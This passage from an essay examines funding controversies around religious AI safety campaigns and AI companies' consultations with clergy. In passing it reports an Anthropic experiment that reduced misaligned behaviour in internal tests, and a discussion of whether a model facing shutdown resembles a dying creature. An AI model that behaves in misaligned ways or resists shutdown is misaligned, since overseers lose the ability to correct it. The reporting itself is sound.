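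Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks shared an essay that called Humans First a fraud. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, had incorporated the group in California. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Schachtel called the group astroturf, meaning a campaign presented as grassroots that others had organised or paid for. Sacks's post drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, and Musk called the essay "troubling".

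Schachtel was right about the group's origin. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and given it a loan, which it would repay from donations. Ornstein had attended the New Orleans meeting as a member of the center's staff. The center denied that effective altruists were using it to plant conservative activists, and said that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. Allen told NBC he had not been "head-hunted and stooged".

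A month after the church meeting, Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with an America First policy on AI. Its new leader, Amy Kremer, had already been running the group's conservative outreach. She came from the Tea Party and had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the cross-party version had been a great idea in theory, but left and right work in completely different ways.

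Kremer rejected the astroturf charge. She said Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years and Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and added, "I don't know who he is." Her answer is compatible with Schachtel's history. Moskovitz's foundation could have funded the center years ago, and the center could have used other money to start Humans First. Kremer could also have taken over a group that others had built and still been sincere. She said stories of chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in. When asked about her critics, she accused unnamed people of taking money from AI companies and keeping quiet.

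Exposure in March did not stop Humans First from recruiting Trump's supporters. More than 60 of his allies, including Steve Bannon, signed its 18 May letter asking Trump to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) described the organiser simply as a conservative group. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) mentioned the center's ties to effective altruism in a single sentence. When Trump later signed a weaker order on AI oversight, Kremer claimed it as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

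The Examiner raised the charge again on the day of the letter, but it seems to have mattered less to these signers than Kremer's record and Bannon's example. Two things limit the comparison with clergy. Humans First had replaced its public leadership before it wrote to Trump, so the letter doesn't show what a group can do after exposure alone. We also can't count the people who refused to sign because of the essay.

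Distrust of a group may spread to the people who support it. Glenn Beck had signed the Pro-Human declaration but held no post in Humans First, yet one reader commented under Schachtel's essay, "shame on Beck for falling for this trap". One comment is weak evidence, but a pastor would notice if a few members of the congregation reacted this way.

Schachtel himself was more generous to Beck. He wrote that Beck's and Bannon's doubts about AI "might be fairly perceived as genuine", because both had spent years attacking transhumanism and the power of Silicon Valley. In his view, the organisers "harvested" those convictions rather than creating them. This is a large concession in an essay written to expose a fake movement, since he still objects to who did the organising but does not claim that the best-known speakers are insincere.

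### *Shepherds for Sale*

Evangelical leaders have faced a similar accusation before. The Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition that campaigned for immigration reform in 2013, worked with the National Immigration Forum, a secular advocacy group. The forum had received grants from the foundations of George Soros, a billionaire who funds progressive causes. Conservative critics said that year that the coalition was not a separate legal entity and that Soros was in effect paying evangelicals to lobby their own churches. The organisers replied that none of his money had paid for their advertisements.

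Megan Basham, a reporter for the conservative Daily Wire, revived the charge in her 2024 bestseller *Shepherds for Sale*. She argued that secular foundations had used evangelical leaders to move churchgoers to the left on immigration, climate change and other subjects. Several leaders she criticised, including J. D. Greear, said she had misrepresented them. Greear, a former SBC president, had signed the 2019 principles on AI.

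The organisers' reply about the advertisements is only partly satisfying, because a grant that covers a group's rent frees other donations for radio time. A better defence is that evangelicals had called for reform before the coalition began in 2012, though outside money may have helped their case reach more people. The National Association of Evangelicals adopted a resolution in favour of immigration reform in 2009, and Southern Baptist delegates called for a path to legal status in 2011.

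It is not clear how much the accusation hurt at the time. Michele Margolis found that evangelical Republicans became more supportive of reform during the campaign, while critics were already making the accusation. Since Djupe and Calfano found that very few clergy had even heard of the coalition, most churchgoers probably never learned who had allegedly paid for it. The damage to institutions may have come later. In June 2025 about 43% of delegates to the SBC's annual meeting voted to abolish the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, which had belonged to the coalition. Immigration was only one of their several grievances.

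The same accusation would be easy to make about AI. Readers of Basham's book already know it and would only have to replace Soros with Moskovitz. The National Association of Evangelicals and Gabriel Salguero's Latino coalition took part in the immigration campaign, and both Kim and Salguero have since signed statements on AI.

One signature on the Pro-Human declaration suggests that secular money does not inevitably bring the distrust back. Kelly Monroe Kullberg of the American Association of Evangelicals helped lead the evangelical opposition to the Immigration Table in 2013. She is about as alert to secular money in churches as anyone in American religion, yet she signed the declaration, which the Future of Life Institute had organised. She may have judged that the institute's donors were different, or that the cause was good enough that the funding didn't matter.

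### Already convinced, or recruited?

No evidence from the AI campaigns supports what Basham's title implies, that leaders sold their opinions. Clergy did not need an AI safety group to persuade them that human beings bear God's image or that chatbots make poor friends. The evangelical principles of 2019 and the SBC resolution of 2023 came before the outreach, and the Vatican had written about AI for years without help from American donors.

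Outside involvement is more of a concern on loss of control, because both of the joint religious statements that made it central in 2025 had help from outside organisations. Even if recruitment doesn't change what a leader believes, it can change which of his beliefs he puts first. A pastor who sincerely worries about lonely teenagers might sign a paragraph on superintelligence because it is in the same statement, and so lend his authority to something he may not have thought about much.

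One way to judge whether leaders' conviction is independent is to look at what they say when nobody has invited them to sign anything. Kim did not lead with the red line when he wrote about the Rome statement in The Wall Street Journal. Russell Moore raised the loss of control in his own column, and Joseph Hutchinson did so from his South Carolina pulpit in a very different style. By this standard, independent conviction exists but is limited, and much of it comes from people the safety groups did not choose.

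In a 2015 experiment on campaign advertisements, Travis Ridout and colleagues found that telling viewers about an unfamiliar group's donors made its advertisements less persuasive. Staying silent about donors would still be unwise here, because Weiss-Blatt, the Bull Moose Project and Schachtel are all looking for links between campaigns and their funders, and the records are mostly public. The Bull Moose Project already accuses effective altruists of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". A pastor who had named his funder from the start could answer that he had nothing to hide. If a reporter revealed the funder first, he would have to explain why he had concealed it or why he had not asked.

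A pastor could also decline the money, since a church can discuss *Antiqua et Nova* or the Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution without outside help. But few pastors have time to write an eight-week course on AI, so someone has to pay the people who write one.

### The companies come to church

AI companies have also been approaching clergy, for different reasons. At the launch of Leo XIV's encyclical, Christopher Olah of Anthropic said of the moral questions raised by AI, "These are not questions a lab can answer." *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reported that Meta, Google and Amazon have also met with the Vatican, and that Microsoft has vigorously pursued religious outreach. Two Microsoft employees help lead the Faith Family Technology Network.

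Anthropic has gone furthest in consulting religious leaders. It wanted advice on the character of its model, Claude, and on Claude's "constitution", a long document describing the values the company trains into the model. About fifteen Catholic and Protestant leaders attended the first meeting in spring 2026, and Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians joined later ones. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, told Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that the company's power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom". Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, told Fauria that Anthropic had engaged with religion more rigorously than other technology companies she had talked to. She said the staff first explained their models in plain language and then listened to the visitors' responses.

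At least one of the company's discussions led to an experiment. Scholars who study how people form character pointed out that a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports markedly lower rates of misaligned behaviour in several internal tests. The company does not yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool. If the result holds up, the discussions have a use beyond publicity.

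In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI also met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" round table. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised it and planned others in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. One of the initiative's main partners is Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later entered British politics. She told the Associated Press, in a report published by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, that regulation "can't keep up" and that she hoped for a set of principles that companies would follow. The Vatican also obtained voluntary principles from Microsoft and IBM in 2020. Clergy who believe that only law will restrain these companies have reason to be wary of a covenant that its supporters present as faster than law.

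Boyd saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' interest, along with a belated sense of moral obligation and, in some people, honest questioning. His own employer also seeks out clergy, though it has no product to sell them. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, raised the more basic objection that people at such meetings assume companies will build these systems and discuss only how to make them good. The same clergy could tell Anthropic how to improve Claude's character and tell Congress to stop the company from building something much more powerful, though a pleasant day at the company's offices might make the second harder.

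Some Christian critics object to how Anthropic held its consultations. In Christian Daily International's *We cannot afford to outsource our thinking* (2026), Dennis Petri joked that preachers were outsourcing their sermons to AI while AI outsourced its catechism to preachers. He thought the way Anthropic consulted the leaders mattered more than what it asked them, and the web address of his original essay includes the phrase "catechism under non-disclosure". Churches expect to argue about doctrine in the open, and believers cannot judge advice given in their name if they never hear it.

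Others fear that the companies will blend religions until nothing distinctive is left. Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, which a Southern Baptist and a Sikh could both object to for opposite reasons. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought and sits on Meta's independent oversight board, told Fauria that living traditions absorb new ideas slowly and organically, while AI "throws it all together".

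The meetings have also covered questions that many Christians would consider off limits. According to Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude, Forgetting Us*, participants in one meeting discussed whether a model facing shutdown resembles a dying creature, and whether it could be a child of God. Some were visibly shaken. Several of those who received bound copies of Claude's constitution thought the company had designed them to look like scripture. Kim, Moore and Baggot have signed a declaration against legal personhood for AI, and a conservative who shares their view may well think it idolatrous for a company to ask clergy whether its product has a soul.

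For clergy trying to reach conservatives, an association with Anthropic may be a greater liability than a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The company has been in a public dispute with the Trump administration, critics link it closely to effective altruism, and it profits from the technology it warns about. AI and Faith has both connections. It is writing discussion guides for evangelical churches with the institute's money, and its executive director, Greg Cootsona, has taken part in Anthropic's consultations. The institute's declaration would prohibit the superintelligence that companies like Anthropic are racing to build.
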